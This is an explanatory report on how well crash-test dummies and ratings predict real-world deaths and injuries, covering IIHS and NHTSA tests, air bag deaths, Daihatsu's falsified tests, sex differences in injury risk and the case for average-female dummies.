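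W is the weight of each car, A is the driver's age, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Suppose a 3,000-pound car hits a 2,500-pound car and the drivers are the same age and sex. In 100 such fatal collisions, the formula predicts 41 deaths in the heavier cars and 83 in the lighter ones, so the extra 500 pounds roughly halves the risk.

Kahane then compared the actual deaths with the predicted ones. In 125 collisions, one car's dummy had a chest reading of 56 g or less in the NHTSA test and the other's had a higher one. Relative to the predictions, deaths were 19 percent lower in the cars with the better readings. Cars from 1983 to 1986 also had a 20 percent lower risk than those from 1979 to 1982, which fits the timing of the improvement in test results.

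This is good evidence that the dummy's readings reflected real drivers' risk of death, because the study's design removes most differences in driving. The evidence covers only belted drivers in head-on crashes between cars, most of which had no air bags. Kahane therefore credits the ratings with saving lives only when a belted driver in a car without air bags hits another car. He doesn't credit later ratings separately because air bags and better belts arrived at the same time, so he would risk counting the same lives twice.

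### Insurance institute ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began crash tests in 1995 and rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original frontal test, the car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph with 40 percent of its width. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, found that in head-on crashes between rated cars, the odds of death were 74 percent lower for the driver of a good car than for the driver of a poor one (confidence interval 28 to 91 percent). Across all types of two-vehicle crash, the odds were 34 percent lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

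The side test, introduced in 2003, drives a barrier shaped like the front of a sport utility vehicle (SUV) or pickup into the driver's side at 31 mph. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, studied vehicles that all had side air bags for the head and torso. Among drivers hit on the left side, 91 in 100,000 died in vehicles rated good and 277 in those rated poor. They estimated that the risk of death was 70 percent lower in good vehicles than in poor ones when vehicles were rated on driver protection alone, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

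Some of that gap may have other causes. Vehicles with a good side rating also had 65 percent fewer deaths per registered vehicle in rear impacts, though the side test hardly resembles a rear impact. Teoh and Lund argue that a stronger cabin helps in many kinds of crash. That is plausible, but the rear-impact figures are not adjusted for who was driving, and careful drivers may have preferred the better-rated vehicles.

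The side rating combines dummy readings with a structural rating based on how far the pillar behind the front door intrudes into the cabin. When Teoh and Lund put all the components into one model, only the structural rating predicted driver deaths to a statistically significant degree. The dummy's torso and pelvis ratings added no detectable predictive power. The model couldn't properly test the head and neck readings because nearly every vehicle did well on them. A stronger side also improves the dummy's readings, so it is hard to separate the effects of structure from what the dummy measures. With more years of data, Teoh and Arbelaez (2022) found in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* that every measurement they examined was linked to drivers' risk of death. Reducing the pillar's intrusion by 10 cm was associated with a 30 percent lower risk. IIHS has good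 reason to measure the car as well as the dummy, since a real occupant may be larger than the dummy or sit elsewhere.

Swedish crash records show a similar link for Euro NCAP star ratings. Five-star cars had a 10 percent lower risk of injury than two-star cars and a 68 percent lower risk of death, though the second figure had a margin of error of 32 percentage points.

A good rating does not make a small car as safe as a large one. In a frontal barrier test, the crash energy depends on the car's own weight, so the test does not show what happens when a small car hits a heavy pickup. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) gives 79 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years for small cars and 24 for midsize SUVs. Driver behaviour also affects death rates. The rate was 90 for the two-wheel-drive Dodge Charger and 127 for the version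 with the more powerful HEMI engine. IIHS adjusts these rates for drivers' age and sex, but cannot adjust them for speed or daily mileage.

### How many lives the ratings saved

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, credit the IIHS ratings with saving 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year, they calculated

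Lives saved = D × E × (g − g₀) / (1 − E × g)

D is the number of deaths in the relevant kind of crash, and E is how much lower the death rate is in vehicles rated good than in the rest. g is the share of vehicles rated good in that year, and g₀ is the share at the start. If 1,000 people died, E was 20 percent and the share had risen from 20 to 90 percent, the formula would give 171 lives saved.

| IIHS test | First used | Lives credited to the test |
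|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% of the width | 1995 | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Front, 25% of the width, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Front, 25% of the width, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |

The formula assumes that without the ratings, the share of good vehicles would never have risen. Schumacher and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of federal rules by comparing only vehicles that had certain safety features, but they did not adjust for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight.

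For the 40 percent test, IIHS estimates that a good rating cuts deaths by 19 percent among belted people and by 44 percent among unbelted people, who account for 17,089 of the lives saved. The larger effect for unbelted people looks odd, because the dummy in that test wears a belt and Kahane thought that designing for belted dummies was least likely to help unbelted drivers. A cabin that keeps its shape could help both groups, but the larger effect probably also reflects other differences between newer and older cars. IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and the true number of lives saved could be much lower. The finding that good ratings reduce deaths is more secure, because NHTSA's head-on study and Farmer's both support it.

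### Air bags that passed the test and killed children

Until 1997, a car with air bags had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph barrier crash, so the bag had to inflate fast enough to catch a man thrown forward. The legal test included no dummy sitting close to the bag, where its force is greatest.

By 1 April 2000, NHTSA's crash investigators had confirmed that air bags had killed 158 people, including 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers, and they were still investigating 38 more deaths. Most of the crashes were at fairly low speeds, and the victims would probably have survived if the air bag had not deployed. The cover could strike them as it burst open, or the bag could hit them as it unfolded. Eighteen of the victims were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads next to the air bag. Nearly all the older children were unrestrained, and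 most had slid forward as the driver braked. According to NHTSA, the victims were all close to the air bag, but did not share an age, sex or height. Short drivers were at risk because they tend to sit near the wheel.

NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people by then. They had saved about 75 drivers for each one they killed, but only about eight front passengers for each one killed. Most of the passengers killed were children.

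Carmakers said the 30 mph unbelted test forced them to use powerful air bags. The changes they made after NHTSA relaxed the test partly support this claim. From March 1997, makers could certify a car in a gentler test that used a sled to imitate the crash. Between the 1997 and 1998 models, 50 to 60 percent of the vehicles that NHTSA surveyed got a less powerful driver's air bag. On average, the pressure in that bag rose 22 percent more slowly.

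But makers had always been free to choose the rest of the design. They could set the air bag deeper in the steering wheel, farther from the driver. Few did so in the early 1990s, but almost half of the 1997 and 1998 models in the survey had a deeper-set bag. Makers also changed how the bag folded, how its cover tore and how many straps held it back. Some had reduced its power before NHTSA changed the rule. The test favored powerful air bags and did not measure the danger they posed at close range, but carmakers chose designs more dangerous than the test required. NHTSA shares the blame, because it had considered the risk to people close to the air bag even before the 1990s.

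In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 air bag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for the 1996 and 1997 models. Parents helped bring the rate down by putting more young children in the back seat. In cars with passenger air bags, the share of infants and toddlers riding there rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999. Early data suggested that the weaker air bags in the 1998 models protected people in serious frontal crashes as well as the old ones had.

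The May 2000 rule added the small female and child dummies to FMVSS 208. To protect children, a maker could design the air bag either to switch off or to inflate gently. To check that it switches off, testers place child dummies on the front seat in child seats, and also unrestrained, sitting, kneeling, standing or lying down. To check that it inflates gently, they put a child dummy against the instrument panel or the small female dummy against the steering wheel, then set off the air bag.

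The switches meant that dummies had to resemble people to a seat sensor as well as in a crash. Toyota told NHTSA that many of the sensing systems had trouble recognising the dummies. The rule lets makers use live children and small women instead for these checks, in which no air bag inflates.

### Strengthening only the side that IIHS tested

By 2012, almost every new car earned a good rating in the 40 percent frontal test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes in those cars. IIHS researchers studied those crashes and designed a harder test, in which only 25 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The impact largely misses the main structures that absorb energy in the front of the car. Makers responded by strengthening the cabin and adding structure near the front corner.

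In 2016, IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, because its structure caved in 13 inches farther than on the driver's side and the door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides, so at least some makers had reinforced only the side that IIHS tested. This broke no rule, saved money and weight, and made little difference to a driver travelling alone. But front passengers had no way of knowing that the car's good rating did not apply to their seat.

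IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Four consumer groups had already asked NHTSA, after the 2000 air bag rule, to run its own offset frontal test on both the driver's and the passenger's side.

Crash records would have taken much longer to reveal the weakness, because many cars carry no front passenger and the effect on deaths is small. Even on the driver's side, Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that the risk of death was only 12 percent lower in cars rated good in the 25 percent test than in cars rated poor, and 11 percent lower in cars rated acceptable. For the passenger's side, Schumacher and colleagues put the effect at 3 percent for belted passengers and 16 percent for unbelted ones. By then, makers had probably applied much of what they learned from the driver's side to the passenger's side,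 and seven SUVs are a small sample of the cars on sale.

### Daihatsu's rigged tests

A maker that strengthens only one side of a car exploits a gap in the test, but the car it tests is still the car it sells. Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, altered the test cars themselves. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, the company admitted that it had cut notches into the front-door linings of cars for side-impact tests to make the linings less likely to break with a sharp edge. Production cars did not have the notches. The admission covered about 88,000 cars, most of them sold under the Toyota name. In May, Daihatsu admitted that for two hybrid models it had submitted pole-impact results from one side of the car as the results for the other.

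In December 2023, an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities in 25 kinds of test. Together with the earlier cases, these affected 64 models, including some that Daihatsu made for other brands and some no longer in production. The oldest case dated from 1989, but cases became more common after 2014. In some crash tests, staff set off the air bags with a timer because the car's own control unit was not ready. Even accurate dummy readings from those tests could not show whether the production car would fire its air bag in time.

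The committee blamed very tight development schedules and held managers mainly responsible because they had left staff no room to fail a test. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its cars. In January 2024, Japan's transport ministry cancelled the type approval of three small trucks, ordered the company to reform and began its own checks. The ministry cleared the other models in stages, and shipments resumed over the following months.

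Crash records did not reveal Daihatsu's cheating, perhaps because most of the cars turned out to meet the standards after all. A better dummy would not have revealed it either. NHTSA partly guards against such cheating by buying its test cars from dealers, since a dealer's car would not have had the notched doors. But the agency tests only a fraction of models each year, and a maker can still falsify the evidence behind its own certification.

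### What crash databases can and cannot correct

NHTSA's detailed investigations of individual crashes revealed the air bag deaths. A table of deaths by car model would have shown that air bags were saving lives overall and could easily have hidden the deaths of children they killed. FARS was more useful afterwards, when NHTSA used it to check whether families had moved children to the back seat. It also helped IIHS find what still killed people in good-rated cars and then measure the effect of each new test.

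It takes years to find out how a test affects deaths, because researchers have to wait until enough new cars are on the road and enough people have died in them. IIHS introduced the driver's side version of its 25 percent test in 2012 and published its study of the effect on deaths in 2023.

Databases can also lack a fact that a study needs. Heavy trailers have rear guards to stop a car from sliding underneath, and NHTSA wanted to know whether its 1998 standard for these guards had saved lives. FARS does not record a trailer's model year, so the agency had to rely on Florida's records, which did. Deaths in rear impacts appeared to be 27 percent lower with newer trailers, but Kahane reports that Florida alone had too few cases to rule out chance. In their study of the side test, Teoh and Lund could not check whether a good chest reading meant fewer chest injuries, because their data did not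 show which injury had killed each driver.

Crash records can also show harm to people outside the tested car, which its dummies can't measure. For the Ram 3500 crew cab, a very large pickup, IIHS counted 204 deaths of drivers in other vehicles per million registered vehicle years, compared with an average of 53 for all models. Very large pickups as a class protect their own drivers better than average, with 24 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years compared with 37. Some of that protection comes from their weight, which also makes them more dangerous to other people on the road.

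## Are women hurt more than men in comparable crashes?

FMVSS 208 represents adults with dummies of an average man and a very small woman, so cars designed around them may protect other women less well. Crash records show that women are more likely than men to suffer moderate injuries in frontal crashes, especially to the legs and feet. The difference is smaller for serious injuries and deaths, and in the newest cars it is too small for researchers to distinguish from zero.

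Published estimates range from no difference to more than four times the odds for women, partly because the studies measure different things. Most injury studies report odds (the number of people injured divided by the number not injured) rather than risk (the share of people injured). Suppose 6 percent of men in a type of crash are injured, which makes their odds 6 to 94. If women's odds are 39 percent higher, their risk is 8.1 percent, or 36 percent higher than men's. The two measures nearly agree here because most people escape injury. In crashes so bad that half the men die, 39 percent higher odds of death would mean that women's risk was only 16 percent higher.

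### Deaths in the same car

Kahane (2013), in *Injury Vulnerability and Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Technologies*, estimated that women in the front seats were 17 percent more likely to die than men in comparable crashes. The estimate uses data from FARS, the census of fatal crashes. It covers vehicles with a driver and a front passenger in which at least one of the two died and either both or neither wore a seat belt.

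The method uses deaths of the other person in the car to account for how severe the crashes were. For example, in cars with a man in the passenger seat, 110 female drivers might die for every 100 passengers who die, compared with 100 male drivers. Women's risk of death would then be 10 percent higher than men's, regardless of the speed or size of the cars. Kahane used a statistical model to make such comparisons at each age and for both seats.

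The 17 percent figure comes mostly from old cars, since 78 percent of the vehicles had no air bags. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with crashes up to 2019. Women's extra risk of death was 18.3 percent in models from 1960 to 2009 but 6.3 percent in models from 2010 to 2020, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. More people wear belts in newer cars, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gap also shrank among belted people.

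For models from 2015 to 2020, women's estimated risk was 2.9 percent higher than men's. NHTSA quoted this figure in a 2026 announcement as evidence that the disparity shrinks in newer vehicles. The trend is well supported, but the margin of error on this estimate is 9.8 points, so women's risk could be anywhere from 7 percent lower than men's to 13 percent higher.

Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found a larger gap. In passenger car crashes from 2010 to 2020, 25-year-old women were 12 percent more likely to die than men of the same age. This doesn't contradict Noh and colleagues, because many of the cars that crashed in those years were older, and because Noh and colleagues also found the widest gap among the young.

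### Injuries in frontal crashes

Studies of injury use a smaller but more detailed source, NHTSA's sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Investigators record the damage, the occupants' size and position, and each injury. Using cases from 1998 to 2008, Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011) found in *Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes* that belted female drivers had 47 percent higher odds of serious injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes.

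Forman and colleagues (2019) studied belted front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. NHTSA's latest study, *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), summarises their results. Women had 2.4 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, 1.7 times the odds of a serious or worse one and 3.8 times the odds of an ankle injury.

Some of that difference arises because men and women tend to drive different vehicles and have different kinds of crashes. According to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*, more than 20 percent of the men crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5 percent of the women. Within each class of vehicle, men also tended to be in heavier ones. When one vehicle hits the side or rear of another, men are more likely than women to be driving the striking vehicle,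 which is the safer one to be in.

Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, measured how much differences between crashes affect the comparison. In frontal crashes generally, women drivers had 3.1 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury and 1.9 times the odds of a serious or worse one. When the researchers kept only crashes in which the air bag deployed and the vehicles were reasonably well matched, the ratios fell to 2.2 and 0.98, so the difference in serious injuries disappeared. In these crashes, women were still more than two and a half times as likely as men to suffer a moderate leg injury. They were also about 70 percent more likely to suffer a serious one, though that difference was not statistically significant.

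### NHTSA's 150 comparisons

Craig and colleagues combined data on crashes from 2000 to 2022, including side impacts, rear impacts and rollovers, as well as unbelted people and rear-seat passengers. They estimated women's odds of 25 kinds of injury, relative to men's, in each of six groupings of crashes. Depending on the type of crash, the models adjusted for up to 22 other factors, including age, height, seat, belt use, vehicle type and the car's change in speed. The table gives the odds ratios for the worst injury a person suffered, with an asterisk where the difference from men is statistically significant. "Near side" means the person sat on the side that was hit.

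| Worst injury | Frontal | Near side | Far side | Rear | Rollover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse (AIS 2+) | 1.46* | 1.05 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 1.55* |
| Serious or worse (AIS 3+) | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 1.61* |
| Severe or worse (AIS 4+) | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Fatal | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

In frontal crashes, women had 2.28 times men's odds of moderate or worse injuries to the foot and ankle, which was the largest difference. The ratio was 1.67 for the arms, 1.61 for the middle and lower spine, and 1.33 for the head. The odds of serious injury in frontal crashes did not differ significantly for any part of the body. When Craig and colleagues pooled all crashes except rollovers, they found significant differences in serious injuries to the arms and legs, with ratios of 1.52 and 1.30.

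Side impacts showed only a few significant differences between women and men, and rear impacts showed none. This is weak evidence of equality in rear impacts, because they accounted for less than a twentieth of the injuries in the sample's non-rollover crashes. Rollovers are the main exception to the pattern of small differences in serious injury. In rollovers, women had almost twice men's odds of a serious chest injury and three times their odds of a serious abdominal injury. But rollovers involved only about 4 percent of the people in the study, and the model for them could not adjust for the change in speed.

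Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 of the 150 comparisons, and men in none. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction. The comparisons overlap, since a broken ankle counts as a foot injury, a leg injury and a moderate injury overall, but chance can hardly explain such a large imbalance.

An earlier version of the study, published in 2023, found the body-region results split fairly evenly between the sexes, but it contained a serious error. To estimate the odds of a moderate head injury, for example, the researchers compared people who had one with people who had a minor head injury, and left out everyone whose head was unhurt. Correcting this shifted the results toward higher odds of injury for women.

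The new estimates may still be too low. About 68 percent of the people in the sample had at least one piece of information missing from their records. The change in speed was missing for 47 percent, height for 35 percent and injuries for 21 percent. Craig and colleagues filled each gap with the value from another person in the sample, chosen at random from a group of similar cases. The only characteristic they name for grouping cases is the vehicle's age. If women's missing injury data could be filled in with men's, and the reverse, the procedure would make any real difference between the sexes look smaller.

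When Craig and colleagues dropped incomplete cases instead of filling in missing values, the odds ratio for moderate or worse injuries in all non-rollover crashes was 1.85 instead of 1.39, and the ratio for foot and ankle injuries was 4.22 instead of 2.17. Dropping incomplete cases can also bias a result, so the higher figures aren't necessarily right. But the treatment of missing data probably explains a good part of the gap between this study and Forman's. Craig and colleagues also point to their newer cars, their longer list of adjustments and their inclusion of unbelted people. Including unbelted people matters little, because the ratio for belted people alone was 1.47.

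The injury data do not clearly show the improvement that Noh and colleagues found for deaths. Craig and colleagues compared the gap between women and men in cars from before and after 2009, for 36 combinations of injury and crash type. The gap was smaller in the newer cars for 21 of the combinations, but only one reduction was statistically significant.

### What the adjustments remove

A study that doesn't adjust for the vehicle shows how women fare in the cars they actually drive, which is useful for advising buyers. Adjusting for vehicle type and weight narrows the comparison to how women would fare in the same cars as men, and that estimate is more useful for deciding whether a car's belts and air bags suit women.

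Adjusting for height is more debatable, because it compares a woman with a man of the same height, and being shorter may be one reason women get hurt. If short people are more easily injured, the adjusted figure understates a typical woman's disadvantage. In Craig and colleagues' sample, 18,158 men but only 474 women were recorded as about 180 cm or taller, so the comparison also depends heavily on tall women and short men.

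Where people sit also matters, because women are more often passengers. TU Graz's *New study* (2026) reports that in Austrian crashes from 2012 to 2024, when a man and a woman were in the same car, the woman was 1.6 times as likely to be injured. This comparison rules out vehicle choice, but the passenger seat may explain some of the difference. The researchers found that the seat's position had a large effect on injury for both sexes.

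A fair comparison must adjust for crash severity, which is difficult. Where investigators could calculate the car's change in speed, it averaged 25.5 km/h for men and 23.6 km/h for women. If a model only partly corrects for this difference, women will look less vulnerable than they are. That may be why Craig and colleagues found slightly lower odds of death for women than for men (an odds ratio of 0.89 in all non-rollover crashes), whereas Noh and colleagues had found a higher risk. When Craig and colleagues limited their sample to cars with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died, the ratio rose to 1.12. This is close to what the FARS method gives for similar years, but it was not statistically significant because the sample was smaller.

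### Whiplash

The lack of a significant difference in NHTSA's rear-impact data is weak evidence about whiplash, the soft-tissue neck injury typical of such crashes. Doctors usually grade whiplash as minor (AIS 1), and the study counted only injuries of AIS 2 or worse. It also excluded crashes after which every car could drive away. Whiplash can disable people for years, and Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, calls it the most common and costly disabling injury among car occupants.

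Injury records show that most car models, though not all, protect men from whiplash better than they protect women. Svensson tested the seats of two cars that had shown significant differences between the sexes in real crashes, the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4. Each seat was tested in rear impacts at 16 km/h, once with an average-male dummy and once with an average-female one. The dummies responded noticeably differently, so a test with the male dummy alone could not have shown how well a seat protects women. Two seats are too few to establish that such tests predict the difference in injuries, but this is unusually direct evidence that the choice of dummy matters.

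Volvo Cars says its anti-whiplash seats equalise the risk for women and men. That is possible, since the gap varies so much between models, but it is a manufacturer's claim about its own product.

### Volvo's claim of equal protection

In October 2026, Volvo publicised a study by its own safety centre as proof that its cars protect women and men equally. Jakobsson and Broberg, in *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection*, used the company's database of Volvo crashes in Sweden, which goes back to 1970. Volvo learns of crashes with high repair costs from an insurer and sends the owners a questionnaire, which about 30 percent now return. Among belted drivers, the share with a moderate or worse injury changed as follows:

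| Model years | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| 1980s | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 1990s | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 2000s | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 2010s | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The paper reports that women's risk fell by 88 percent, and Scelsi (2026) repeated that figure in *Volvo*, written for the Italian car site ClubAlfa. But a drop from 12.3 to 2.1 percent is a reduction of 83 percent. The 88 appears to be a mistake, because it is also the upper end of the paper's confidence interval. Scelsi added that Volvos had protected both sexes equally since the 1970s, but the first row of the table contradicts this.

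The improvement for both sexes is large and convincing, but the evidence that their risks are equal is weaker. Only about 34 women in the newest group had such an injury. By a rough calculation, women's risk in those cars could be from 30 percent lower than men's to 55 percent higher, a range that includes the ratio of 1.46 that Craig and colleagues found in frontal crashes. Jakobsson and Broberg also compared risks without adjusting for age, height or crash severity.

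An advantage of using a single make is that the men and women were in similar cars. In frontal crashes of 1980s models, 3.6 percent of women and 3.5 percent of men had a moderate or worse leg injury, and in 1990s models women had slightly fewer of these injuries than men. This differs sharply from the American results. Either Volvo's footwells suited women better, or the women in its database had less severe crashes.

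*Positiv udvikling for især kvinder i trafikken* (From and Dohm, November 2026) reports that Danish figures show a similar trend to Volvo's. Women used to have the higher risk of injury, and their position has improved markedly. This national trend supports the idea that the gap is narrowing, but it could also reflect changes in what women drive and how they drive.

### Four explanations

Vehicle choice explains much of the difference in serious injuries, as Brumbelow and Jermakian showed. It cannot explain why women were more likely to die than men sitting beside them, or why the difference in leg injuries remains when the cars are well matched.

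Some parts of women's bodies may be easier to injure. A smaller ankle presumably breaks under a lower load, and women on average have weaker neck muscles to steady the head. Thinner bones seem to be only a partial explanation. Women lose bone faster than men after menopause, so the gap should widen with age. TU Graz did find that the difference in injuries was most evident among people over 50, but Noh and colleagues found that women drivers aged 65 or older were less likely to die than men of that age. Abrams and Bass conclude that known differences between the sexes do not account for the gap in deaths.

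Posture is harder to study because crash records rarely describe it. Short drivers sit closer to the pedals and the wheel, which put some of them at risk from the dangerous air bags of the 1990s and may put their feet nearer to a collapsing footwell. NHTSA describes a study of belted people who died in recent frontal crashes, in which personal factors such as age, height, belt use and seat position contributed to the deaths of 32 percent of the women and 18 percent of the men. Because these factors include both posture and physique, the percentages don't isolate the effect of posture.

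The last explanation is that engineers tuned belts and air bags to male dummies. The narrowing gap in deaths fits this explanation, since small female dummies entered American tests from 2000 onward. But over the same years, more vehicles came with belts that tighten in a crash and then limit their force, and these could have helped women whichever dummy engineers used. Brumbelow and Jermakian also found that safer vehicle designs had reduced most kinds of injury at least as much for women as for men, which is evidence against the idea that the improvements mainly served men.

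The dummies may matter more for what they do not measure. The most consistent difference in injury between the sexes is in the foot and ankle, and FMVSS 208 sets no injury limit below the knee for either adult dummy. Carmakers have therefore had little legal reason to protect anyone's ankles, and this may harm women more because their ankles break more easily. Researchers cannot use crash records to separate this explanation from the others, because there is no fleet of cars designed around an average woman to compare with the existing one.

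## Would other dummies or computer models protect more people?

The only dummy modeled on an adult woman in American frontal crash tests is the small female Hybrid III, which weighs 49 kg and represents someone about 151 cm tall. Linder and Svensson (2019) note in *Road safety* that Swedish girls reach this size at 12 or 13.

Engineers made the dummy largely by scaling down the average man. UN Regulation 137 says they derived it from "scaled data" for the male Hybrid III. The pelvis is an exception, as *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* (Jermakian, 2022) says its design is specific to women. Women tend to have wider hips, less muscle and a lower centre of gravity than men. These differences can change how a seat belt fits, but the dummy does not reflect most of them, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

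NHTSA adopted the dummy to represent small people, not women in general. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) says the dummy can assess injuries to "small-statured adults and teenagers", whom air bags had put at risk.

### Where the small woman sits

NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022) gives the seating positions in American tests. The table combines them with those in UN regulations:

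| Test | Average-male dummy | Small female dummy |
|---|---|---|
| US standard, frontal, belted, 56 km/h | Both front seats | Both front seats, in a separate crash |
| US standard, frontal, unbelted, 32–40 km/h | Both front seats | Both front seats, in a separate crash |
| US standard, frontal, 40% of the width, 40 km/h | Absent | Both front seats |
| US ratings, frontal, 56 km/h | Driver | Front passenger |
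| US standard, side barrier, 53 km/h | Front seat | Rear seat |
| US ratings, side barrier, 62 km/h | Front seat | Rear seat |
| US standard, side pole, up to 32 km/h | Front seat | Front seat, in a separate crash |
| US ratings, side pole | Absent | Driver |
| UN Regulation 94, frontal | Both front seats | Absent |
| UN Regulation 137, frontal | Driver | Front passenger |
| UN Regulations 95 and 135, side | Front seat | Absent |

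The American standard covers small women drivers better than the ratings do. Only one of the three rating tests puts the small female dummy behind the wheel, although carmakers have more reason to compete on ratings than on a standard every car must meet. Even under the standard, the unbelted test covers impacts up to 30 degrees either side of head-on for the male dummy but only 5 degrees for the female dummy.

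No regulation in the United States or Europe requires a dummy of an average woman.

### The bookend argument

NHTSA officials told GAO that the average-male dummy represents average adults of both sexes, while the small female dummy represents smaller adults and older children. The argument is that a car that protects people at both ends of this range should also protect those in between.

In American measurements published in 1983, an average woman's height and weight were about midway between those of a small woman and an average man. Linder and Svensson give her size as 161.8 cm and 62.3 kg, and the midpoint is 163.2 cm and 62.3 kg. Americans have since become heavier, and GAO puts the average woman at 161 pounds (73 kg), only 10 pounds less than the male dummy. Jermakian, who runs vehicle research at IIHS, therefore considers the male dummy the best available tool for checking that belts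 and air bags can restrain a typical person of either sex.

But a person between two dummies in size is not necessarily between them in injury risk. Suppose a car's belts yield at a low force for anyone under 60 kg and at a higher force for everyone else. The small female dummy would get the lower force and the male dummy the higher one, and both might pass. A 62 kg woman would also get the higher force, though her bones may be much weaker than the average man's, and no test would show whether it would break her ribs.

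Seat position could cause a similar problem. Testers put the small female dummy's seat all the way forward and the male dummy's seat in the middle of its track. Most people, whatever their size, sit in neither position. Researchers told GAO that moving the seat by even a few inches between tests would encourage carmakers to design for more of the people who sit elsewhere.

Astrid Linder, a Swedish traffic safety researcher, and her colleagues argue that an average woman's body differs from a man's in more than size. Linder and Svensson cite measurements in which women's neck muscles could produce 40 to 50 percent less turning force than men's. When researchers compared people of the same size, women's necks were still 20 to 32 percent weaker. Women's necks are also thinner for their length and tend to curve less when seated. Scaling a man's neck down to a woman's height would miss these differences.

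They matter most where muscles and posture have a large effect, probably in slow rear impacts rather than in a 56 km/h barrier crash. The evidence for an average female dummy is likewise stronger for whiplash than for frontal crashes.

### Testing seats with an average woman

Whiplash tests usually use BioRID, a dummy that represents an average man and has a flexible, jointed spine. Linder's group and its partners developed EvaRID, a computer model of an average woman for the same kind of test, and a physical prototype called BioRID 50F. The newer SET 50F and SET 50M dummies represent an average woman and an average man. Top Gear gives the female dummy's size as 162 cm and 62 kg. According to Futurum Careers' *Road traffic safety for dummies*, no standardised test uses an average female model.

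Whiplash tests often use the neck injury criterion (NIC), which compares the motion of the top and bottom of the neck:

NIC = 0.2a + v²

Here a is the difference in horizontal acceleration in metres per second squared, v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and 0.2 is an approximate neck length in metres. If a is 50 and v is 2, NIC is 14, just under the recommended limit of 15. In simulations by Linder, Holmqvist and Svensson, EvaRID had a higher NIC than BioRID at all three crash severities in Euro NCAP's whiplash test.

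Physical tests suggest that the choice of injury criterion matters as much as the choice of dummy. Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, ran six sled tests at 16 km/h on Saab 9-3 seats. These seats have a head restraint that moves in a crash, and injury records show that it reduced men's risk more than women's. Both dummies had NIC values well below the limit, so by that measure the seat protected both. But a version of NIC for forward motion of the head relative to the body was almost twice as high for the female dummy. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the restraint pushes an average woman's head forward. A regulator that added the female dummy but kept the original NIC could have missed this difference.

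Linder and Svensson cite Swedish research in which men in seats with reactive head restraints had a 70 percent lower rate of permanent impairment, while women had a 13 percent higher rate.

Svensson's 2026 tests of a Saab 9-3 seat and an Audi A4 seat cannot show that comparing male and female dummies reliably identifies seats that protect women less well than men, because neither seat protected men and women equally. The two dummies might respond differently in every seat just because one is smaller. To show that the method works, researchers would need to test a larger group of seats without knowing their injury records, and then predict which ones protect women less well.

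The prototype female dummy's designers scaled it down from the male BioRID, and Linder criticises the regulatory female dummy for the same weakness. Differences between the two BioRID dummies may therefore reflect size and weight more than anatomy. They would still be a reason to test with a dummy representing an average woman, since current whiplash tests have no smaller dummy.

Linder told Top Gear that without such tests, people can learn how well a car protects women only by looking at injury statistics, long after the car goes on sale. Linder has also argued that using only male models to represent average adults conflicts with the EU treaties' commitment to equality between women and men. That commitment is a reason to put equal effort into women's safety, but it does not show that a new dummy is the best use of that effort.

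### Too few women among the cadavers

A female dummy has to be based on data from women, but for decades most of the cadavers used in crash research were close in build to the average-male dummy. GAO reports that NHTSA, researchers and carmakers all see a shortage of tests on women. Researchers told GAO that the cost of cadaver experiments limits how many NHTSA can fund.

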